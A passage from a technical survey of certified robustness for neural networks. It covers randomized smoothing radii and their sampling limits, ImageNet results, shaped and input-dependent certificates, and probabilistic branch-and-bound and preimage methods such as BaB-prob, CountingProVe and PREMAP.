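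The probability of this half-space falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. With p = 0.9, a move of length σ reduces it to 0.61, and a move of 1.28σ reduces it to 1/2. Since no other set with the same initial probability falls to a lower one, the winning class keeps its majority for any move shorter than 1.28σ.

The half-space is itself a possible classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Earlier guarantees were looser. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the first came from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random computation reveals about its input. PixelDP, the noisy network in the PROVERO experiments, uses this approach.

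With many classes, the winning class may have less than half the vote. Cohen and colleagues' general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses the runner-up's probability q. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up 20%, the radius is 0.36σ, whereas the simpler formula certifies nothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this matters most at high noise levels, where the votes are more scattered.

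For the small network with violation density 5/16, the failing input nearest to (5/8, 3/8) is 0.125 away. With σ = 0.1, about 88% of noisy copies are safe, including those that land outside the square, so the theorem guarantees that the smoothed network is safe within 0.118. This radius is slightly less than the original network's 0.125, and finding it doesn't require knowing where the boundary lies.

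### How far the samples reach

For a large network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues first run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it reports the radius, which is too large with probability at most 0.001.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 1.26σ, so sampling reduces the radius very little. The reduction is much larger when p is close to 1. Even if every copy agrees, the radius cannot exceed the values in this table.

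| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p, with 99.9% confidence | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Doubling the radius from 3.81σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies. Multilevel splitting might need far fewer, but Cohen and colleagues decided against it because it lacks a formal guarantee.

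The other way to get a larger radius is to increase σ, but this works only up to a point. In the small network, the safe region narrows to a 90-degree wedge far from the square, so with very large σ only about a quarter of the noisy copies of any input near the square are safe. The smoothed classifier would then report a failure everywhere in the square. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that the certified radius first grows with σ, then shrinks to zero as the noise becomes too large relative to the decision region.

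### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a change of distance 1 can alter one value by the full range, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

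In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) has the best results for 2025.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

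The 2019 paper lists σ = 0.5 for the result at radius 2. This is probably a misprint, since the certified radius at that noise level would be only 1.91 even if 100,000 copies all received the same label.

Much of the progress came from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. A diffusion network trained to remove noise from images cleans each copy, and an ordinary pretrained classifier then labels the result. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form one classifier. The denoiser makes mistakes, so Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on the noise patterns that led to the most damaging mistakes.

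The evaluation used only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points. The improvement since 2019 is still clear, but the lead over the previous denoising method is uncertain. At radius 1, for example, that lead is 64% to 59%.

### Certified regions shaped to the data

A ball extends equally far in every direction, so the nearest decision boundary limits its size even if every other direction is safe for much further. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, fit the region to the network by using a different noise level σᵢ for each coordinate. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, which contains every perturbation δ with

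√(δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δₙ²/σₙ²) < Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of the certified region can be measured by its smallest radius or by its volume. The smallest radius, min σᵢ·Φ⁻¹(p), is the largest distance that is safe in all directions. The volume is proportional to the product of all the σᵢ times the n-th power of Φ⁻¹(p). Since volumes in high dimensions are unmanageably large or small, Eiras and colleagues report a "proxy radius", which is Φ⁻¹(p) times the geometric mean of the σᵢ. It equals the ordinary radius if the region is a ball.

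The two measures can rank certificates differently. For two-dimensional inputs with p = 0.9, a noise level of 0.25 in both directions gives a disc of radius 0.32. Noise levels of 0.2 in one direction and 0.8 in the other give an ellipse with 2.56 times the area but a smallest radius of 0.26. The ellipse covers more perturbations, but the disc protects better against an attacker who can choose any direction.

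In high dimensions, the proxy radius, which is based on volume, barely depends on the weakest direction. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values. If p stays the same, halving the noise level for one of them halves the smallest radius but lowers the proxy radius by less than 0.0005%. A region with a large certified volume can therefore have a very small worst-case guarantee.

To avoid this trade, Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's. Their method maximizes the volume while keeping the smallest radius at least as large as the best ball's radius. In one ImageNet experiment, which measured distance as the sum of absolute changes (ℓ1), the average smallest radius was 0.730, against 0.729 for balls, and the average proxy radius was 1.513, against 0.729. The certified volume was therefore far larger, but the guarantee against an attacker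 limited by total change barely improved.

In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) extend these shaped regions to many kinds of noise and train networks to choose the noise levels. They show that the noise can have a nonzero mean without weakening the guarantee. A well-chosen mean can raise p, which increases both the volume and the smallest radius.

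An average can also mislead when every region is a ball. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), by Sun, Mao and colleagues, proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that always returns "cat" is right about every cat, and its certified radius on those images grows without limit as σ increases. The paper recommends reporting the distribution of p over the test images instead.

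### When the noise depends on the input

Shaping the region to each image creates a gap in the proof. The theorem compares votes at two inputs under the same noise, so it no longer applies if the method chooses new noise levels for the attacked image. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs an example in which tuning σ separately for each input produces an invalid certificate.

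Eiras and colleagues handle this by adding a memory. Once the system has certified a region around an input, it gives every later input in that region the same class, and it shrinks or rejects new regions that would overlap with old ones. With this memory, a network trained by Cohen and colleagues' method reached a certified accuracy of 62% at radius 1 and 61% at radius 1.5, compared with 41% and 31% under fixed noise. The 61% is higher than Hedayatnia and colleagues' 56%, but the two results are not equivalent, because the memory has to grow with use and the order of the inputs can affect the answers. If an attacked image arrives before the original, no stored region protects it.

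*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the memory. It proves that the theorem still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball, and it uses a second smoothed classifier to choose that level. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add. On ImageNet, the method certified 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. Fixed noise with σ = 0.5 certified more at radius 1 (52.4%) but nothing at radius 2, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 copies is 1.6.

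### The smoothed classifier and its costs

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network can be as fragile as before. The two can also disagree, as they do near the point (3/4, 1/4), where the small network's safe region is a 135-degree corner. An input just inside the corner is safe, but only about three eighths of its noisy copies are, so the smoothed classifier reports a failure. The certificate covers the deployed system only if that system is the smoothed classifier, which requires running the network many times for every decision.

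A vote among a few copies may be enough for everyday predictions. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, was right 65% of the time and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can often force an abstention by moving an image, within its certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied, but cannot make the other class win there.

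Certification takes much longer, about 110 seconds per image in the 2019 experiments. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. They also show that certified accuracy falls sharply if the network has not been trained on noisy images. Their method approximates the network by a linear function near the input and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result, which made certification up to 494 times as fast on small devices. But the confidence bound accounts only for error from sampling the fitted distribution, so the true p may be lower than the bound if the approximation is poor.

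Another approach is to build a network whose output provably cannot change faster than a known rate, its Lipschitz constant. One run gives a certificate, because this constant and the gap between the top two outputs together determine how far the input must move before the prediction can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that multiplying the layers' constants usually gives too high a rate, so the network has to be designed to keep the bound tight. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report scaling such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. The certificates are deterministic and need no voting, but the method, unlike smoothing, cannot be applied to an arbitrary existing classifier.

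Smoothing's remaining uncertainty is easier to reduce. At a confidence of 99.9% per image, an average of up to 50 in every 50,000 certificates could be wrong. With 100,000 copies, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only lowers the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

### Other distances in high dimensions

The most serious mathematical limit concerns attacks that may change every pixel a little. Researchers usually measure these by the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. If all n values change by t, the ℓ2 distance is t√n. For an ImageNet image, √n is 388, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 protects against a change of only 0.0026 to every value, about two thirds of one brightness level. Protection against changes of 8 levels would need an ℓ2 radius of about 12.

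Better-designed noise cannot remove this obstacle. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible network, the noise in almost every pixel must grow in proportion to √n, until it overwhelms the image.

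For ℓ2, Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image becomes four times as wide and four times as high, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the radius can both be four times as large. But the ℓ2 size of the same visible change also grows by a factor of four, because the change now affects 16 times as many pixels, so the larger radius gives about the same protection as before.

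*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that the ℓ∞ barrier applies to any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise. More information about the network could therefore allow a larger radius. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two attempts to increase the radius. One samples the network under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case classifiers that limit the standard radius. The other assumes that real images lie near a surface of much lower dimension and reduces the input to that dimension before smoothing.

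## Guaranteed lower and upper bounds from splitting the input region

Branch and bound analyses the original network, unlike randomized smoothing. It gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's violation density. It divides the input region into boxes and uses the network's weights to prove that some boxes are safe throughout and others fail throughout. The failing boxes give the lower bound, and adding the undecided boxes gives the upper bound, just as failing and unexplored paths do for a program.

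Many verifiers that answer yes or no already work this way, but they can stop at the first failing box. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, extend the method to probabilities. Their solver repeats four steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Compute a range that is certain to contain the network's output over each box.
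3. Count a box as failing or safe if its whole range is on one side of the threshold, and update the two limits.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and return to step 1.

The limits are valid after every round, so the user can stop as soon as they are tight enough.

### Interval arithmetic on sixteen boxes

The simplest way to find an output range is interval arithmetic, which computes the smallest and largest possible result of each operation in turn. For example, one input box for the small network with violation density 5/16 has x1 between 0.75 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.25. The first unit's input, x1 + x2 − 1, is between −0.25 and 0.25, so its output is between 0 and 0.25. The second unit's output, x1 − x2, is between 0.5 and 1. The network's output is therefore between 0.5 and 1.25, so the whole box fails.

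On the 4 × 4 grid, this calculation proves that 2 boxes fail and 8 are safe. (Two of the safe boxes reach the threshold of 1/2 at a single corner, which has no area.) The other 6 are undecided, so the violation density is between 2/16 = 0.125 and 8/16 = 0.5.

The boundary of the failing region passes through only two of the six undecided boxes. The other four are undecided because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they had separate inputs. Where x1 is between 0.75 and 1 and x2 is between 0.25 and 0.5, the first unit's output is smallest at x2 = 0.25 and the second's at x2 = 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds these two minimums to get a lower bound of 0.25, although the network's output is never below 0.5 there.

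Cutting each undecided box into four produces 24 smaller boxes, of which 6 fail, 6 are safe and 12 are undecided. The lower and upper bounds tighten to 0.219 and 0.406, which halves the gap between them. Another round of cutting halves the gap again, to 0.094.

### Two lines for each unit

Linear bound propagation gives tighter ranges because it tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. It computes two linear functions of the inputs, one never above the network's output and one never below it. A well-known version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and others introduced in 2018.

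A ReLU unit needs no approximation if its input z has the same sign throughout the box. If z can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, two lines enclose the unit's output:

- The upper line is u·(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the output's values at the two ends of the range.
- The lower line is α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. The resulting linear functions are easy to minimize and maximize over a box, because each input can be set separately to one end of its range.

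In the box where interval arithmetic gave 0.25, both units are always on, so x2 cancels out and their sum is exactly 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 0.5. The box therefore fails, and so does its mirror image above it. This raises the lower bound on the density from 0.125 to 0.25 with the same 16 boxes.

The neighbouring box, with x1 between 0.5 and 0.75 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.5, remains undecided. The first unit can be on or off there, and its upper line allows an output of up to 0.625, although the true maximum is 0.5. Splitting the box by that unit's sign is enough to decide it. The output is x1 − x2 where the unit is off and 2·x1 − 1 where it is on, and neither exceeds 0.5 in this box.

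The table compares several ways of dividing the square. In the last three rows, the bounds come from measuring the part of each piece where the linear functions prove failure or safety.

| Division of the square | Pieces | Limits on the density |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 boxes, interval arithmetic | 16 | 0.125 to 0.5 |
| The same, with each undecided box cut into four | 34 | 0.219 to 0.406 |
| 4 × 4 boxes, linear bounds | 16 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
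| No division, linear bounds | 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Split by the sign of the first unit, linear bounds | 2 | 0.281 to 0.667 |
| Split by the signs of both units, linear bounds | 4 | 0.3125 exactly |

Splitting by both signs gives the exact density because the network is linear on each of the four pieces. But these pieces are triangles, and finding the probability of a piece that is not a box can be hard in high dimensions.

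### PROVEN and the limits of a single pair of bounds

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an early method of this kind, bounds the network's output between two linear functions without splitting the input region. Wherever the lower function exceeds a threshold, the output does too, so the probability that the lower function exceeds the threshold is a lower limit on the probability that the output does. The upper function gives an upper limit in the same way. These probabilities are much easier to compute or bound than those of the network's output, because a linear function of random inputs is only a weighted sum.

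For the whole square, the two linear functions are 2·x1 − 1 and x1 + 1/2. The first is at least 1/2 when x1 ≥ 3/4, so at least a quarter of the square fails. The second is at least 1/2 everywhere, so it cannot rule out failure anywhere. PROVEN cannot improve such a result with more computing time because it does not divide the region.

For robustness, the relevant output is the margin between the right label's score and another label's score. Suppose the noise is independent and symmetric in each pixel and changes no pixel by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that the margin stays positive with probability at least

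1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²S))

where μ is the lower linear function's value at the original image, if positive, and S is the sum of its squared coefficients. A worst-case guarantee needs a much larger μ, because it has to allow for every pixel moving in the most harmful direction at once. With 784 equal coefficients, a 99.99% guarantee needs a μ only about 15% as large.

The gains in practice were smaller. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, accepting a 99.99% guarantee instead of certainty raised the average permitted change per pixel from 0.032 to 0.056. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, the increase was only 11%. The gains were probably limited because the linear bounds are loose. Lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% would raise the MNIST figure only to 0.058, so the bounds must become nearly useless for changes of about that size.

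PROVEN's results for Gaussian noise are less secure. The linear bounds hold only while every pixel stays within its permitted range, and Weng and colleagues allow a standard deviation of up to a third of that range. At that maximum, a single pixel stays inside with probability 99.7%, but 784 independent pixels all stay inside only about 12% of the time. The linear bounds are not guaranteed to hold in the other 88% of cases, so they cannot support a 99.99% guarantee by themselves.

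### Boxes with exact probabilities

The solver by Boetius and colleagues avoids this problem because its boxes can cover the whole input space. If an input has no upper limit, the solver cuts that input's range at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which leaves less and less probability in the unbounded part.

The probability of each box must be computable from a formula. This is possible when the inputs are independent and each has a known cumulative distribution, and also for mixtures and Bayesian networks built from such distributions. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the solver adds a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent Gaussian values into correlated ones, and then divides the space of the independent values into boxes.

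Bounds on several probabilities can also settle a fairness question. In the earlier hiring example, suppose the solver has proved that the program invites 43% to 45% of group B and 55% to 57% of group A. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is then between 0.754 and 0.818, so the program may or may not meet the four-fifths threshold. If further splitting lowers the upper bound for group B to 44% and raises the lower bound for group A to 56%, the ratio is at most 0.786, and the program certainly fails to meet the threshold.

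Boetius and colleagues prove that their method is complete, meaning that it eventually reaches a verdict, under two conditions. First, the quantity must not exactly equal its threshold, because bounds that converge on 0.8 from both sides could never establish whether the ratio is above or below a threshold of 0.8. Second, the inputs whose output lies exactly on the boundary must have probability zero. The solver can meet both conditions by moving a threshold very slightly.

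The proof also requires a splitting rule that eventually cuts every input. The rule that worked best in the experiments cuts whichever input seems likely to improve the bounds most, so it may never cut some inputs. A variant that periodically cuts the longest side does eventually cut every input, and it performed similarly. The implementation does not account for floating-point rounding errors, so its bounds are certain only if those errors are harmless.

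The experiments ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. On a set of fairness problems with two or three inputs and one or two hidden units, the median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for an older tool, FairSquare, on the problems both solved. Robustness problems for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, took an average of 21 seconds each. The published average for the earlier tool SpaceScanner was 33 minutes.

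Boetius and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from census data, with one to eight inputs and up to 10,000 hidden units in a single layer. Their solver finished seven of the eight problems within an hour. These are large improvements, but the problems still have very few inputs.

### Using samples to choose the cuts

Cutting a box in the middle can be inefficient if the boundary of the failing region runs near one side. Li and colleagues find better places to cut by running the network on random points in the box, favouring points whose outputs are close to the safety threshold, and fitting a regression tree to them. The tree divides the box into smaller boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls.

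The samples affect only the positions of the cuts. CROWN still has to prove that each hull is safe or failing, so an unlucky set of samples makes the bounds looser but not wrong. The method assumes Gaussian inputs, for which the error function gives the probability of a hull. If the inputs are correlated, it aligns the hulls with the directions of correlation. Li and colleagues argue that the gap between the bounds falls below any chosen size after enough rounds.

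The experiments, however, used a weaker stopping rule, which ends the search once every undecided hull has at most a small probability. The probabilities of many such hulls can still add up to a large gap between the lower and upper bounds.

| Networks | Inputs | Gap with hulls | Gap with ProbStar | Time with hulls | Time with ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | 0.015 to 0.076 | 0.046 to 0.120 | 47 to 386 s | 145 to 747 s |
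| Rocket landing, four problems | 9 | 0.079 to 0.652 | 0.357 to 0.832 | 13 to 34 s | 117 to 225 s |

ProbStar, an earlier tool, follows each linear piece of a ReLU network. The gap between its lower and upper bounds was wider than the hull method's in every case, but on eight of the nine ACAS Xu networks it proved a higher lower bound on the probability of failure. For one of these networks, the hull method put the probability of safety between 0.985 and 1, so the network might never fail. ProbStar's upper bound of 0.997 shows that it sometimes does. Since both sets of bounds are meant to be guaranteed, a user can combine them and conclude that the probability of failure is between 0.003 and 0.015.

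Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks, whereas Boetius and colleagues report 21 seconds. The two experiments are not comparable, because Li and colleagues always cut the longest side, while Boetius and colleagues used their faster splitting rule. The search in the hull experiments also had to continue until every undecided region was tiny, while a question about a threshold is settled as soon as both bounds are on the same side of the threshold.

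### Why many inputs defeat input splitting

The wide gaps for the rocket networks reflect a general problem. Undecided boxes collect along the failing region's boundary, which has n − 1 dimensions when the network has n inputs. Halving the width of the boxes therefore halves the gap but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. That number doubles each round in the small network, from 6 to 12 to 24, but grows about 16-fold per round with five inputs and about 256-fold with nine. Better cuts reduce the number of boxes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this growth still occurs with their method in the worst case.

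Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image just once would create about 10²³⁶ boxes, far too many to analyze. Halving only one pixel's range creates two boxes, but it narrows the range of a linear bound by less than 0.1% if every pixel has the same influence on that bound.

### Splitting by the signs of units

A unit's sign can depend on all the pixels at once, so splitting on that sign can help much more than splitting on one pixel. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses this kind of split to bound probabilities. It selects the piece with the widest gap, chooses a unit that can be either on or off there, and creates one piece for each case. The chosen unit is linear in each new piece, so CROWN no longer has to approximate it.

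A ReLU network has finitely many units, so finitely many splits are enough to fix the sign of every unit that could vary. The network is then linear on each piece, and the lower and upper bounds are equal. Wang and Tsiotras use this to prove that the method finishes in finite time if it can compute the probability of each piece exactly. Splitting along input coordinates usually brings the bounds together only gradually, because boxes cannot match a slanted boundary exactly.

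Wang and Tsiotras tested whether each network kept the right label ahead of one other label with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise. The table shows how often each method produced a conclusive result within two minutes. The last column gives the better result from BaB-prob's two rules for choosing units.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
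| cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting on the inputs works well up to about five input dimensions, and splitting on the signs of the neurons' pre-activations is clearly better from 30 dimensions up. The advantage of sign splitting shrinks as networks get larger, because the number of possible sign patterns grows exponentially.

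The order of the splits also matters. One of BaB-prob's two rules splits units layer by layer, from first to last, so the bounds on each unit are already exact when it is split. This rule worked better on fully connected image networks. The other first splits the units expected to tighten the output bound most, and it needed up to 100 times fewer splits on convolutional networks.

The noise in these tests was very weak. For MNIST, 99.7% of it fell within a total distance of 0.02 from the image, a typical change of about 0.0007 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a fifth of one brightness level. Stronger noise would leave more units undecided and make the problems harder.

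### Where certainty becomes confidence

Splitting by signs avoids the problem of too many boxes but makes each piece harder to measure. PROVEN needs the distribution of a single weighted sum, which has a simple formula for Gaussian inputs. After 20 splits, BaB-prob needs the probability that up to 21 correlated weighted sums all satisfy their conditions, which has no simple formula. If the inputs were uniform, each of these probabilities would be the volume of a polytope divided by the volume of the input region.

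Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate every such probability from 100,000 random samples. Their theorem gives guaranteed bounds, but the reported verdicts hold only with a stated confidence. They calculate that this confidence exceeds 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the verdicts. The true confidence may be somewhat lower, because the program checks its estimates after every split and can stop as soon as they look conclusive. Each check is another chance to stop on a misleading estimate, and the calculation accounts for only one check.

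Once the method uses sampling, testing the network directly is a serious alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100,000 runs of the network on noisy images would determine with 99.99% confidence whether the true share is above or below 95%, without any splitting, provided the observed share differs from 95% by at least 0.7 percentage points. BaB-prob's samples require only weighted sums instead of full runs of the network, but it needs a new set of estimates for every piece.

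The main reason to prefer branch and bound is certainty, so the calculation of each piece's probability matters as much as the bounds on the network. Boxes whose probabilities have known formulas preserve that certainty, but only for networks with few inputs. To be certain as well, BaB-prob would have to replace every sampled probability with guaranteed bounds, which for uniformly distributed images means bounding the volumes of polytopes in hundreds of dimensions.

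## Describing the inputs that satisfy a property

Branch and bound finds boxes in which every input violates the property, but only adds up their probabilities. A program that keeps the list of boxes can also describe the failing region and compute the violation density from their volumes. For the small network with violation density 5/16, the list might begin with the strip where x1 is at least 3/4.

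Marzari and colleagues name several uses for such a list. Engineers can draw new training examples from the failing region, or block inputs that fall in it at runtime. A list can also help explain a fault, since an engineer can learn more from knowing that the network always fails when x1 is at least 3/4 than from a density of 0.3125.

If the property concerns only the network's current output, a monitor can run the network and reject a bad output without a list of the inputs that cause it. Knowing the region of bad inputs is more useful for planning ahead, for example to steer a vehicle away from states in which its controller would fail.

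### Splitting boxes until each is settled

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues introduced #DNN-Verification, the problem of counting the inputs on which a deep neural network (DNN) violates a property. Their exact counter halves boxes of inputs until each box is entirely safe or entirely failing, which also produces a complete map of the input region. For each box, it calls a verifier up to twice, to check whether any input fails and whether any is safe.

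On the small network, two cuts isolate the strip where x1 ≥ 3/4. The two failing triangles beside it have slanted edges, which no finite set of boxes can match, so on continuous inputs the splitting would never end. Marzari and colleagues therefore assume the inputs lie on a fine grid.

### A randomized range for the density

Their faster method, CountingProVe, gives up the map and returns only a range for the violation density. To get the lower end of the range, it does the following:

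1. It samples failing inputs from the current box.
2. It cuts the box at the median of these inputs along one coordinate, so that each side has about half the failures.
3. It keeps one side at random and discards the other.
4. It repeats these steps until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
5. After s cuts, it multiplies the number of failures in the last box by 2ˢ to estimate the total, then multiplies the estimate by 2^(−β) as a safety margin.

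CountingProVe runs this procedure t times and keeps the lowest estimate. To get the upper end of the range, it applies the same procedure to the safe inputs and subtracts the resulting share from 1.

In the small network, half of the failing area lies to the right of x1 = 27/32. If the method cuts there, each side contains a failing area of 5/32, and doubling either one gives the correct 5/16. If it cuts at x1 = 1/2 instead, all the failures are on the right side, so the estimate is either 0 or 5/8. The average is still 5/16, but the lowest of many estimates will almost certainly be 0, a valid but useless lower bound.

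The proof relies on the average estimate. Wherever the cuts fall, each failing input survives s random choices with probability 1/2ˢ, so the average estimate before the safety margin equals the true density. After the margin, the average is 2^(−β) times the true density. By Markov's inequality, a single estimate exceeds the true density with probability at most 2^(−β), and all t estimates exceed it with probability at most 2^(−βt), which is 0.8% for β = 0.02 and t = 350.

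Marzari and colleagues claim the same confidence, above 99%, for the whole range, but their proof supports it only for each end separately. Either end could be wrong, so the guarantee for both together is about 98.4%.

| Network | Inputs | Exact density | CountingProVe's range | Time for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 2 | 20.78% | 19.70% to 22.60% | 42 min |
| Random network | 2 | 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.50% | 34 min |
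| Random network | 5 | Not finished in 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.20% | 122 min |
| Random network | 10 | Not finished in 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | Not finished in 24 hours | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | Not finished in 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

A narrow range requires a small β and therefore many repetitions. For the network with an exact density of 55.22%, a run with β = 1.5 and five repetitions took only 32 seconds but gave a range of 19% to 84%.

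CountingProVe scales better than the exact algorithm, but plain sampling is far faster and gives the same kind of guarantee. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ran ACAS Xu 2.1 on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds, and 0.75% of them failed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true failure rate is within 0.16 percentage points of that figure with 99% confidence. CountingProVe took four hours to produce a range 4.56 percentage points wide.

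When no input fails, an ordinary verifier is the better tool. For ACAS Xu 3.3, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that no input fails, while CountingProVe took 245 minutes to compute an upper bound of 2.54% on the share of inputs that fail.

### Polytopes inside and around the preimage

Polytopes, unlike boxes, can follow slanted boundaries. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) builds a list of polytopes that provably lie inside a preimage. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to polytopes that together contain the whole preimage.

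PREMAP uses the same kind of linear lower and upper functions as branch and bound. The inputs where the lower function meets the output condition form a polytope inside the preimage, and those where the upper function meets it form a polytope that contains the preimage. For the small network, the lower function 2·x1 − 1 gives the strip x1 ≥ 3/4, which is 80% of the failing region.

An output condition with several parts gives one inequality for each part. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that assigns positions on a 2 × 2 square to four parking lots, one in each quarter. The network assigns a position to the first lot when that lot's score is at least as high as each of the other three, so each polytope has three inequalities. The true preimage has an area of about 1, while the inequalities printed in the paper give an outer polytope of area 1.39 and an inner one of area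 at most 0.64.

PREMAP then improves the approximation by splitting the part of the input region where the gap between the polytope and the preimage is largest, as estimated by sampling. It splits either along an input coordinate, trying each and keeping the one that seems to improve the volume most, or by the sign of a unit, preferably one that is on for about half of the sampled points. It also adjusts the slopes of the linear functions to improve the polytope's volume, whereas an ordinary verifier adjusts them to tighten the bound at the worst point.

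The process stops when the polytopes reach a target volume, often expressed as coverage, the share of the preimage they contain. PREMAP usually estimates volumes by sampling, so a reported coverage of 90% is approximate, but every point in an inner polytope is guaranteed to satisfy the property. Inner polytopes can therefore serve as a list of permitted inputs. For a list of forbidden inputs, outer polytopes of the failing region are suitable because together they contain every failure.

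*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* compares PREMAP with an exact method on VCAS, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The exact method needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes on average. PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 13 seconds. On a harder flight-control task, Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP produced 1,002 polytopes in 11 minutes but covered 78.7%, short of the 90% target.

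### Accepting a box after enough samples

ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, replaces the proof for each box with a statistical test. It runs the network on n random points in a box and accepts the box as safe if all of them are safe. If they all fail, it lists the box as unsafe. In mixed cases it cuts the box and tests the parts, up to a chosen limit on the number of cuts.

The test limits the box's impurity, the share of its volume that does not belong in the list. Purity is the remaining share. In the small network, a box with x1 ≥ 0.7 covers 87% of the failing region, more than the strip's 80%, but its purity is only 91% because some of the added inputs are safe.

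If a box has purity below R, the probability that all n points pass is less than Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and n = 1,379, this bound is just under 0.001. If all 1,379 points pass, we can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe.

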